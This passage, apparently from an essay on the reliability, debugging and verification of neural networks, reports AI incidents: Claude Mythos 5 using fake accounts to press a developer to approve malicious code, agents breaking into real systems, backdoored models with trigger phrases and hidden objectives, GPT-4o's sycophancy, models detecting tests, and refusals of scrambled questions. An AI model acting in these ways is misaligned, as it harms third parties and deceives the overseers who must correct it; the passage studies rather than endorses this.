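Language models can also lose many of their weights and still work. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites earlier work in which researchers removed 30 to 50 per cent of a model's weights without retraining it, though performance collapsed soon after that point. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) reports a similar pattern in six models, which kept 90 to 98 per cent of their performance with three-quarters of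 the relevant neurons left, and 44 to 88 per cent with half left. In both cases the researchers tried to keep the most important parts, so random damage would probably do more harm.

### Random errors in the weights

Computers store each weight as a string of bits (ones and zeros). A memory fault can flip one of these bits, which can do more damage than deleting the weight. In one common 16-bit format, flipping a single bit can change a weight from 0.5 to about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which would swamp every other signal.

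*Rotated Robustness* (2026) tested random bit flips in a small language model that stored its weights as 8-bit whole numbers, a format in which no single weight can become that large. In each of 500 trials, every bit had a 3 in 10,000 chance of flipping. The paper measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing among, so lower is better. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most trials, but it rose above 100 in 26 of them and reached 6,442 in the worst.

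*SANAI* (2026) found less resilience. Its unprotected language models fell to chance accuracy at every error rate tested. The rates went as high as 8 per cent of bits, far more damage than in the other experiment. With error-correcting codes, which store extra bits so that a computer can find and correct flipped bits, the models predicted text almost normally with up to 6 per cent of bits flipped.

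Larger models withstand more damage. In *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025), an attack that flipped 5,000 bits reduced a model with 1.5 billion weights to 5 per cent accuracy, while a model with 70 billion weights still scored 58 per cent. This fits the connectionists' explanation, because the same number of errors affects a much smaller share of the larger model.

### Super weights

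Some language models depend on a single weight. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that removing one such "super weight" could raise perplexity about a thousandfold and reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. One example was Llama-7B, which has about 7 billion weights. In a demonstration in *Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025), the intact model named mustard as its favourite condiment. Without its super weight, it produced a string of unrelated symbols.

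*The Super Weight*, Apple's summary of the research, explains how one weight can matter so much. The super weight is usually in an early layer, where it produces an extremely large signal. Later layers pass this signal along, and it lowers the probability of very common words such as "the". Without it, those words become much more likely, and meaningful words become less likely. Although the model has billions of weights, many of its later calculations rely on this one signal, just as the neuron relied on a single source for half its total.

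Subramanian and colleagues confirmed the effect in five models. Removing one weight from Mistral-7B cut its score on a four-option science test from 80 to 26 per cent, where guessing would score about 25. They found no effect in five other models and concluded that the problem was not universal. But in those five they had removed the largest weights, and Apple had reported that removing thousands of weights larger than the super weight did little harm. Those models may have super weights that the search missed.

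Newer designs may depend less on single weights. Many recent language models are mixtures of experts, which contain many small subnetworks ("experts") and use only a few for each piece of text. Wesel searched four of these models for super weights and removed the candidates. Three still wrote coherent text, but Qwen3-MoE did not. Wesel suggests that training usually penalises these models for relying too much on any one expert, and that Qwen3-MoE's developers applied the penalty more loosely. Testing this would require expensive training runs.

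Whole experts can still be indispensable. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025), removing a few of them left both Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1 producing repetitive text and unable to reason. Most experts matter much less. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (2026) found that raising the share of experts removed from 10 to 20 per cent, starting with the least important, lowered a model's average score by less than one point.

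*Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) presents a general method for finding fragile weights in models. It multiplies each weight by the slope of the error with respect to that weight. The product roughly estimates how much the error would change if the weight changed by a given percentage. A weight of 2 with a slope of 3 scores 6, while a weight of 10 with a slope of 0.1 scores 1. Removing about 1,500 weights chosen this way, or one in every two million, reduced a 3-billion-weight model's scores to near zero on most tests. Removing the same number chosen by size or slope alone did far less damage.

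Some of the damaged models failed in less obvious ways. One question said that Greg, walking with his three younger siblings, found $20 and split it equally. One damaged model divided the money among three people, leaving out Greg, while another repeated his name endlessly.

Kurzweil's claim is therefore mostly right about limited random damage but wrong about damage to the most important weights. This weakness is unlikely to delay AI much, because computers copy files accurately and developers can give those few weights extra protection.

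### How tiny changes to a picture add up

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that they could make an image classifier fail by changing a picture so slightly that people could not see the difference. The network correctly classified the original photograph as a school bus but classified the altered one as an ostrich. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. Other networks, including some trained on different photographs, often misclassified the same altered pictures.

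Ian Goodfellow, Szegedy and another colleague offered a simple explanation in 2014. A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers, each giving the brightness of one colour at one point. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and a network multiplies each number by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and answers "bus" if the total is above zero and "ostrich" if it is below.

An attacker changes every number by 0.01, too little for a person to notice. Each change moves the total by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. If the attacker picks the direction of each change at random, most of the changes cancel out, and their typical combined effect grows only with the square root of the number of changes. But an attacker who knows the weights can lower the numbers with positive weights and raise those with negative ones, so every change pushes the total down.

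| Numbers in the picture | Typical effect of random changes | Effect of chosen changes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1 million | 0.1 | 100 |

A colour photograph of 600 by 600 pixels contains about a million numbers. Suppose a network labelled a photograph of a bus by computing a weighted sum of these numbers. Small random changes to them would almost never alter the label, but equally small changes chosen to push the sum in one direction could change it to "ostrich". Real networks are more complicated, but they consist largely of such sums, and their output responds to small changes in nearly the same way.

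The arithmetic also shows why a network that withstands random noise can still be vulnerable to an attacker. Spreading a decision over a million small contributions protects it when a few of them are wrong, but an attacker can push on many of them at once. Written programs have a similar weakness, since hackers look for the rare input that triggers a bug. Kurzweil's claim fails for inputs chosen by an opponent, and networks may be worse than written programs here, because a program that compares two passwords exactly can't be fooled by one that is almost right.

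### Typos, rewording and irrelevant details

Most users are not attackers, so ordinary mistakes matter more than attacks. Language models once handled some of these mistakes badly. In a 2024 experiment, researchers added an irrelevant remark to school arithmetic problems. One problem mentioned that some of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average, and some models subtracted the small ones. Accuracy fell by up to 65 per cent, according to *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026).

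More recent models do much better, but they still lose some accuracy. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice tests without changing the correct answers. They tried several versions of each kind of alteration, and the table gives the percentage points of accuracy lost to the most harmful version of each, averaged over the six tests.

| Alteration | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B |
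|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, odd spacing and other changes to words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Extra spaces, quotation marks or line breaks around the question | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added material, such as emotional phrases | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

These figures are for the worst alteration of each kind, so the usual loss is smaller. Letting Claude reason step by step made it more accurate overall, but the average loss from three word-level changes fell only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

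Typos harm language models partly because the models process text in chunks called tokens. A common word is often a single token, but a typo such as "expkains" breaks it into fragments that were rare in the model's training data. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, put typos in a tenth of the words in four tests. GPT-5.4's score fell from 91 per cent to 82 when the typos replaced letters with neighbouring keys, and to 86 when they swapped letters. With its reasoning mode on, its score fell further, from 91 per cent to 76 and 82 respectively. Adding fillers such as "um" barely affected the smaller models in the study.

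Part of this loss is unavoidable. If a typo turns 15 apples into 16, no reader can recover the original number. Four smaller models were retested on arithmetic questions they had answered correctly, this time with characters swapped. They got 77 per cent wrong when the swaps changed a number and still got 33 per cent wrong when they did not, so lost information cannot explain all the errors.

The best models can also cope with much stranger text when told how to decode it. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) took problems from a hard maths competition and reversed the words, mixed two problems letter by letter, or wrote the text around the edge of a rectangle. They told the models how to undo each change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro held up well, while models that anyone can download lost up to 54 per cent of their accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6 refused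 to answer many of the scrambled questions.

Logic questions gave a more mixed result. "If it rained, the street is wet" means the same as "if the street is not wet, it did not rain", so a consistent reasoner should handle both. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) rewrote 350 questions in several such ways. GPT-5.4 scored 87 per cent for overall consistency, and o4-mini, an older model built to reason before answering, scored 97 per cent.

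Irrelevant details now do the most harm when they resemble the information a model needs. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) gave models partly worked solutions with unnecessary steps added or some steps missing, and the accuracy of GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly changed. But in *Lost in the Noise* (2026), irrelevant passages lowered accuracy more when they were more similar to the question, and the models also reasoned for longer. *When RAG Fails to Equalize* (2026) asked factual questions about companies. In one group, GPT-5 answered a little over half the questions correctly, but adding irrelevant text made about half of those answers wrong.

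The leading models of December 2026 are newer than any in these tests and may be less sensitive. Even so, Kurzweil's claim holds up fairly well here. Many written programs would reject a misspelt command, while a good language model usually works out what the user meant. But average scores decline more smoothly than performance on any single question. A loss of five points means that, on balance, one answer in 20 has changed from right to wrong, often with nothing to warn the user.

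### Waymo and the construction closure

Driverless cars are a good test of how trained systems handle unfamiliar situations, because such situations constantly arise on roads. On 5 November 2026, three cars operated by Waymo, Google's sister company, entered a closed construction area on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, California. In another incident in San Francisco, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the state called the company's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from freeways (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

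Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that Waymo had already paused freeway rides nationwide and made corrective changes after similar incidents in May. The company brought the rides back gradually from late July, but its cars continued to enter construction areas. Waymo says the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

Waymo has an excellent safety record by its own figures. Over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and in 95 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury. Sataua quotes Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, warning that Waymo keeps changing its software and cars, so results from older miles may not apply to the current system. The record is also weak evidence about freeway safety in particular, because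 Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California only in November 2025.

A driverless car can be much safer than human drivers on average but much more dangerous in rare situations. Suppose human drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance, 99 in ordinary traffic and one in unusual situations such as road closures. Suppose also that a driverless car avoids nine-tenths of the ordinary crashes but is eight times as likely to crash in the unusual situations.

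| | Ordinary crashes | Unusual crashes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Driverless cars | 9.9 | 8 | 17.9 |

In this invented example, the driverless cars have 82 per cent fewer crashes in total, the same as Waymo's figure, despite being eight times as dangerous as people in unusual situations. Nobody has shown that Waymo's cars crash more in closures, but the example shows that cars can have a good average and still have a serious weakness. The average also depends heavily on where the cars drive. If unusual situations became ten times as common, the totals would be 109 crashes for people and about 90 for the cars, so the cars would have only 18 per cent fewer.

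These failures look strange because people and trained systems make mistakes in different situations. Human drivers crash when they are tired, drunk or looking at their phones, and computers don't have these problems. But almost every human driver understands that cones and workers mean a road is closed, even if the layout is new. A trained system may have learned from thousands of closures and still misread one with an unfamiliar arrangement of cones. Its mistakes are also more likely than a human driver's to be repeated, because every car runs much the same software. Three Waymo cars, for example, entered the same closure.

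We cannot be sure that a neural network caused these mistakes. Waymo's system combines trained networks with written code, and a faulty map or a badly written rule could also send a car into a closure. The incidents are evidence about the whole system, which relies heavily on training.

A driving program made entirely of written rules would almost certainly do worse. Its programmers would have to anticipate every arrangement of cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and R1's builders could not even do this for computer cabinets. Waymo's cars handle many scenes that nobody described in advance. Kurzweil was therefore right that learning reduces brittleness in new situations that resemble the training data in the ways that matter. A trained network can still fail when a rare detail changes what the car should do.

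Rare situations are also hard to learn from. If one kind of closure occurs once every 10 million miles, 270 million miles will contain only about 27 examples. Developers can simulate more examples, and faster computers let them run more simulations, but somebody still has to realise that this kind of closure exists, as with R1's unusual orders.

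## Can a trained network be debugged or verified?

A programmer who hears about a bug usually reproduces it, finds and fixes the code that causes it, and runs tests to make sure nothing else broke. Suppose an online shop charges customers twice when they double-click the "buy" button. The programmer double-clicks it, traces the second charge to a missing check, adds the check and reruns the tests, perhaps in one afternoon. Developers of trained networks try to follow the same steps, but each step is harder and its result is less certain.

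### Faults that come and go

A language model usually picks each word at random from the likely candidates, so a fault can appear on one run and not on the next. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and gave it internet access. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

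At that rate, a developer needs 13 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once, and at least 13 clean runs after a repair to be similarly confident that the repair has made it rarer. A fault that appears once in 10,000 runs requires about 30,000 runs in each case.

Developers also have to notice the fault. A crash in an ordinary program usually leaves an error message, but a model that does something harmful may leave only a normal-looking record of its work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 records for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests. The search found three incidents but missed a fourth, which was in records it had left out. Anthropic then scanned 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case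 as serious.

### Tracing a calculation

Once developers can reproduce a fault, they need to find its cause. They can print every number inside a network, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so its value means little by itself. Interpretability researchers therefore train a second network to represent the first one's activity as a combination of "features", many of which match a recognisable idea such as Texas or a rhyme. They then calculate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer.

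Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

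Asking the model how it reached an answer is less reliable. To add 36 and 59, the model combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When the researchers asked how it did the sum, its answer described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

The method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then it captured only part of the calculation and did not explain why the model attended to some earlier words and not others. A prompt of a few dozen words could take a person several hours to analyse. A programmer with a debugger has a much easier job, because people wrote the program with names and steps that were meant to make sense.

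Researchers may not need a full explanation to find a serious fault, though. In another Anthropic experiment from 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could inspect the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. This is encouraging, but the teams knew there was something to find, and the successful ones got much of their evidence by searching the training data.

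### Editing a single fact

If researchers know which weights store a fact, they can try to change those weights directly. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues changed one layer of a language model so that the model's output placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

Such edits can have side effects. Suppose a network describes each landmark by two numbers, multiplies them by the weights 4 and 0, and adds the results to score the landmark's link with Paris. An editor wants to remove the Eiffel Tower's link without changing the others.

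| Landmark | Description | Original score (weights 4, 0) | First edit (0, 0) | Second edit (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | 1, 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Louvre | 0.6, 0.8 | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |
| Notre-Dame | 0.8, 0.6 | 3.2 | 0 | 1.8 |

The first edit also stops the model from placing the Louvre in Paris. The second protects the fact about the Louvre but still lowers Notre-Dame's score, and with only two weights to change, it can't protect both. A real model has far more weights but also far more facts to protect, and nobody has a list of them.

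Later experiments found these problems in real models. Edited models often failed to update facts that followed from the new one, such as which country the tower was in. In 2024 Wanli Yang and colleagues found that a single edit could sometimes ruin a model's performance on unrelated tasks. Peter Hase and colleagues had found in 2023 that knowing where a model stored a fact did little to help choose which layer to edit. In an ordinary program, by contrast, a programmer who finds the faulty line normally knows where to make the repair.

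### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Developers more often correct a model by training it further. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it much more flattering. The updated model also encouraged users' anger and impulsive decisions.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI tested several changes separately and then combined them. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial but that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

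For example, suppose the main reward favours an honest reply over a flattering one by 2 points, and each of three new changes favours the flattering reply by 0.8. Any one change leaves the honest reply 1.2 points ahead, but all three together put the flattering reply 0.4 points ahead. This is another case of the rule that changing anything changes everything, which Google's engineers described as a source of technical debt.

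OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and decided to go ahead. It finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see the problem and changed the model's written instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

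The programmer Simon Willison compared OpenAI's account of what he called a personality bug to "a good outage postmortem", the report engineers write after a service fails (Willison, 2025). The comparison is fair, since OpenAI found the missing test and could return to a version that worked. But restoring the old version removed every change in the update, including any useful ones. OpenAI did not have to find the weights responsible for the bug, and its account does not identify them.

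### Training on insecure code

Training a model on one task can also change its behaviour on unrelated ones. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not warn the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the retrained model's rate was about 6 per cent.

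*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and that it did not appear when the training code was secure or when the user wanted insecure code for teaching. The code alone therefore cannot explain the result. One plausible explanation is that the model learned to act like someone who would secretly give a user dangerous code, and that this carried over to other subjects.

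In a further experiment, Betley's team trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared in the request. The model gave harmful answers to the unrelated questions about half the time when the phrase was present, and less than 0.1 per cent of the time when it was absent. A tester who did not know the phrase would probably have missed the fault and concluded that the model was safe.

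Researchers at OpenAI later found a feature inside GPT-4o that was most active on text from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model give harmful answers, and weakening it made the retrained model behave better. Further training on about 120 examples of secure code was enough to remove the measured misbehaviour from one model. This work is close to debugging, though the researchers already knew which training had caused the fault and which questions revealed it.

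### A proof about one neuron

Tests cover only the cases somebody tries, whereas formal verification can cover every case in a given range. Suppose a neuron takes two inputs, a and b, and computes 3a − 2b + 1, replacing any negative result with zero. Its developers want to be sure that its output stays above 1 whenever a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.1 and 0.3.

The output is lowest when a is as small as possible and b as large as possible:

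3 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.3 + 1 = 1.6

This one calculation proves the claim for infinitely many inputs.

Larger networks are harder to verify because their neurons share inputs. If two neurons both output x, which lies between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one from the other, the answer is always 0. But a verifier that looks only at each neuron's range must allow for 1 − 0 and 0 − 1, so it gives a range of −1 to 1. It can narrow this range by treating the cases where each neuron's output is zero and where it is positive separately. With 300 neurons there can be as many as 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so modern tools use rough ranges to rule out most of them and split only the rest.

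### How large a network can tools verify?

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 3,373 problems in the main track. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent. It proved the desired property in 1,982 cases and found an input that violated it in 1,182.

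| Network | Weights | Typical property |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Gives suitable advice across a range of positions and speeds |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Label stays the same when every colour value changes slightly |
| Image classifiers for 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | As above |
| VGGNet16, an older image classifier | 138 million | Label stays the same when between one and all of the colour values change |

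GPT-3 had about 1,270 times as many weights as the largest of these networks. The small vision transformers may be a better comparison, since GPT-3 is also a Transformer, and it had over 2 million times as many weights as they did. Their developers deliberately made them shallow and narrow so that tools would have a chance of verifying them.

The 94 per cent also depends on which problems people entered and how long the tools had to solve them, so it does not mean that tools can verify 94 per cent of what users would like to know.

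Networks that are easier to verify also tend to be less accurate. One network in the competition, trained to make such proofs possible, labelled 83.5 per cent of small test photographs correctly. For 66 per cent of the photographs, α,β-CROWN could prove that the label stayed correct under changes of up to 2 steps on a 255-step brightness scale. A similar network trained to withstand changes of 8 steps labelled 57 per cent correctly, with proofs for 35 per cent. Ordinary classifiers label more than 95 per cent of such photographs correctly, but without this guarantee.

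Verifiers have bugs too. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one such answer from the winner. The tools may improve quickly, since a team at Stony Brook University used the coding agent Claude Code to produce the second-placed verifier in two months. That verifier settled only 56 fewer problems than the winner.

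### Nobody can write the specification

A proof can show only that a network meets its specification, a limit Brooks pointed out for ordinary programs. For the collision-avoidance networks, engineers specified ten properties. One is that the network must not advise that there is no conflict when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. They could write this property because the network's five inputs are quantities such as distance, angle and speed.

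Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of a photograph's brightness values, so researchers verifying an image network usually take a photograph with a known label and prove that small changes to it do not alter the network's answer. This rules out some adversarial examples, but it does not show that the network will recognise a pedestrian in a new photograph.

One problem in the competition uses a partial solution. Its network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The researchers put an image generator in front of the network, so the inputs become the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. Engineers can write requirements about those inputs, but the proof covers only images the generator can produce. The proof does not apply to a snowy taxiway if the generator never produces snow.

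This is even harder for a language model. OpenAI had a written rule against flattery before the GPT-4o update. Former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025) that the company's specification "has an entire section on how the model shouldn't be sycophantic". But that section is in English, and a proof would need a formula that sorts every possible reply into flattering and not flattering. Developers could train a second network to do the sorting, but they could then prove only that the model's replies pass the second network's test, which may be wrong.

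For some tasks, developers can avoid this problem by checking the model's output instead of the model. A proof checker could certify the proof of the Riemann hypothesis even though nobody could explain how Claude's weights had helped produce it. People can also check a program this way if it has a precise specification, but they can't check advice to someone who is angry with their family this way.

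### What outside reviewers could conclude

Without a proof, developers have to argue from tests, monitoring and past experience that a model is safe. Anthropic made such an argument in its August 2026 risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed it for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from the models was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", meaning that the models might still have harmful aims that nobody had found.

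Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication but did not remove anything from it.

Reassurance based on what models cannot do will weaken as they improve, and evaluators already have trouble measuring those limits. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model did too well for METR to set an upper limit on its abilities. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably carry out research projects lasting several weeks by itself. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

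### Drugs and aircraft engines

People rely on many things that nobody fully understands. No single programmer understands all of a large operating system. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, and researchers still disagree about how they work. Aviation regulators let twin-engine airliners fly far from the nearest airport partly because their engines have a record of rarely failing. By this argument, developers of neural networks can also rely on careful statistics.

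This is a good reply to anyone who demands a complete explanation before using a network, but a weaker one to the concern that networks are hard to debug. A programmer who does not understand a whole operating system can still read the part that failed, and the system's designers have usually limited how far a fault can spread.

Statistics also work best when future cases resemble past ones. A drug's chemical formula stays the same after the trial, but OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. Some users also search for unusual ways to make a language model fail, which patients don't do with drugs. And while a drug acts the same way inside a trial as outside it, models sometimes infer that they may be in a test. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this or better training explains the improved behaviour of newer models.

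It is hard to show by testing that a disastrous failure is rare, even when conditions stay the same. To be 95 per cent confident that a failure occurs less than once in a billion hours, testers need about 3 billion hours without one, or 342,000 years on one machine. To meet such targets, aviation engineers also analyse how each part can fail and add backups, which is hard to do inside a network whose parts nobody can identify.

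A popular model does gather experience quickly. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the flattering update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If each had only one conversation a week, a fault that affects one conversation in a million would affect about 500 people in the first week. Developers can find such a fault much sooner than any test team would, but only after it has reached the public.

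### Does opacity slow progress or only trust?

The opacity of trained networks supports the software argument only if it delays the arrival of capable AI. If people merely distrust a capable model once it exists, the forecast date does not change.

So far, the opacity of trained networks seems to have limited trust in them much more than their capability. Language models went from writing short passages of text to proving famous conjectures while researchers could explain only a small part of how they worked. Developers can train a network without explaining its results, as long as they can score them. If a vision network misses bicycles, for example, they can add pictures of bicycles to its training data without finding the weights that caused the error.

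Opacity probably slows research somewhat. When a training method fails for no clear reason, researchers have to run more experiments to find out why, and large experiments are expensive. The delay should be longest for abilities that are hard to score, because developers lack both an explanation of the failure and a reliable test of the ability. Nobody seems to have measured how much time is lost.

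Distrust can also slow progress if it leads developers to hold back. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents. She also writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, so companies have no agreed test to pass before they speed up again. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), an agent that OpenAI was testing hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI then announced on 18 August that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems.

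These slowdowns are evidence that opacity can affect timelines, but their size is unclear. OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem three weeks after the announcement, though it may have trained the model earlier. A longer pause could delay human-level AI by years if companies or governments insisted on understanding each model before building the next. That delay would depend on what they required and how fast interpretability improved, neither of which can be estimated from programmers' past productivity.

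## How far do engineering failures hold back large training runs?

Developers have to finish training a large model before they can test or debug it. Training the largest language models requires tens of thousands of processors to work on one calculation for weeks or months. Most of these are GPUs, chips first designed for computer graphics. With so many processors running at once, failures are so frequent that the training software has to handle them routinely.

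### One processor can stop them all

In each training step, every GPU works on its share of the text or of the network. The GPUs then combine the slopes they have calculated, update the weights and begin the next step together. According to *SCOUT* (2026), a paper on locating faulty machines, a step can go no faster than its slowest participant and halts if any participant stops. A training run on 10,000 GPUs therefore normally stops when it loses one, whereas a website with as many servers can send visitors to the others.

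If each GPU fails on average once every T hours, n GPUs have n/T failures an hour, so a run that uses them stops about once every T/n hours. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* puts T at about 50,000 hours, or nearly six years, based on Meta's training of Llama 3. The table uses this figure and assumes that each restart takes 10 minutes.

| GPUs | Time between stops | Share of time left for training |
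|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 hours | 99.7% |
| 16,384 | 3 hours | 95% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 67% |
| 300,000 | 10 minutes | None |

A stop also destroys any progress since the last checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights and the optimiser's records. Engineers lose less work if they save more often, but saving takes time too. If a save takes c seconds, the run saves every t seconds, and it stops every F seconds, then the share of time lost is

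c/t + t/(2F)

The second term accounts for the work lost in a failure, which comes, on average, halfway between two saves. The loss is smallest when t = √(2cF). Epoch AI estimated that each save in the Llama 3 run took 2.5 seconds, and the run stopped about every 11,000 seconds. The best interval was therefore about 4 minutes, with a loss of 2.1 per cent. Saving once an hour would have lost 16 per cent. Neither figure includes restart time.

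### From OPT-175B to 100,000 GPUs

People once did much of this work by hand, as they did when training Meta's OPT-175B, a language model about the size of GPT-3. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that they trained it on 992 GPUs over about two months. Hardware failures forced them to restart the run manually at least 35 times, and they estimated that there were more than 70 automatic restarts. For each manual restart, they paused the run, tested the machines, removed the suspect ones and resumed from a checkpoint.

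The training itself also went wrong. At times the model's error began to rise, and the team had to return to an earlier checkpoint and make the optimiser take smaller steps. Partway through, they switched to a different optimiser, but progress soon stalled and they switched back.

Meta published the engineers' 114-page logbook. Lockwood estimates in *OPT-175B* that the GPUs were training for only 52 to 59 per cent of the run. The estimate is probably a little low because it assumes the GPUs always ran at the highest speed Meta reported.

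By 2024, Meta could use far more GPUs and waste less of their time. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days of training a model with 405 billion weights on about 16,000 GPUs. The run stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of those stops, mostly for maintenance. The other 419 were unexpected and came about three hours apart on average. Meta attributed about 78 per cent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults and 13 per cent to software bugs. Still, the run spent more than 90 per cent of its time on useful training, and only three stops needed significant manual work. The model's error also stayed under control without intervention.

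Better hardware explains part of the improvement. The OPT-175B run had at least one hardware failure per 14,000 GPU-hours, and at that rate the Llama 3 run would have stopped about every 50 minutes. Automation also mattered, because no team could restart a run by hand eight times a day and keep most of its GPUs busy.

| Run | GPUs | Useful time |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 | 52–59% |
| Llama 3 405B | about 16,000 | over 90% |
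| ByteDance, three-month run | 9,600 | up to 97% |
| Meta, recurring run | about 32,000 | 95–97% |
| Meta, restarting every GPU after a failure | about 100,000 | 44% |
| Meta, restarting only the affected group | about 100,000 | 80% |

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, got its high figure partly by not looking for the exact cause of a fault. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* that their system may remove a group of eight machines when only one or two are faulty. This leaves a few good machines idle for a while, but thousands of others resume training sooner. If replacing machines doesn't help, the system restores an earlier version of the training code.

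Engineers' own mistakes often caused failures. Wan and colleagues traced 92 incidents in their larger jobs whose symptoms could have come from either hardware or code, and code or settings caused 47 of them (51 per cent). This share is much larger than Meta's 13 per cent, but it covers only three ambiguous symptoms. Some stops were useful. Across all of ByteDance's training jobs, 17 per cent of incidents were engineers stopping a job to change its code or data. In two large runs, such changes made training 1.25 and 1.58 times as efficient as at the start.

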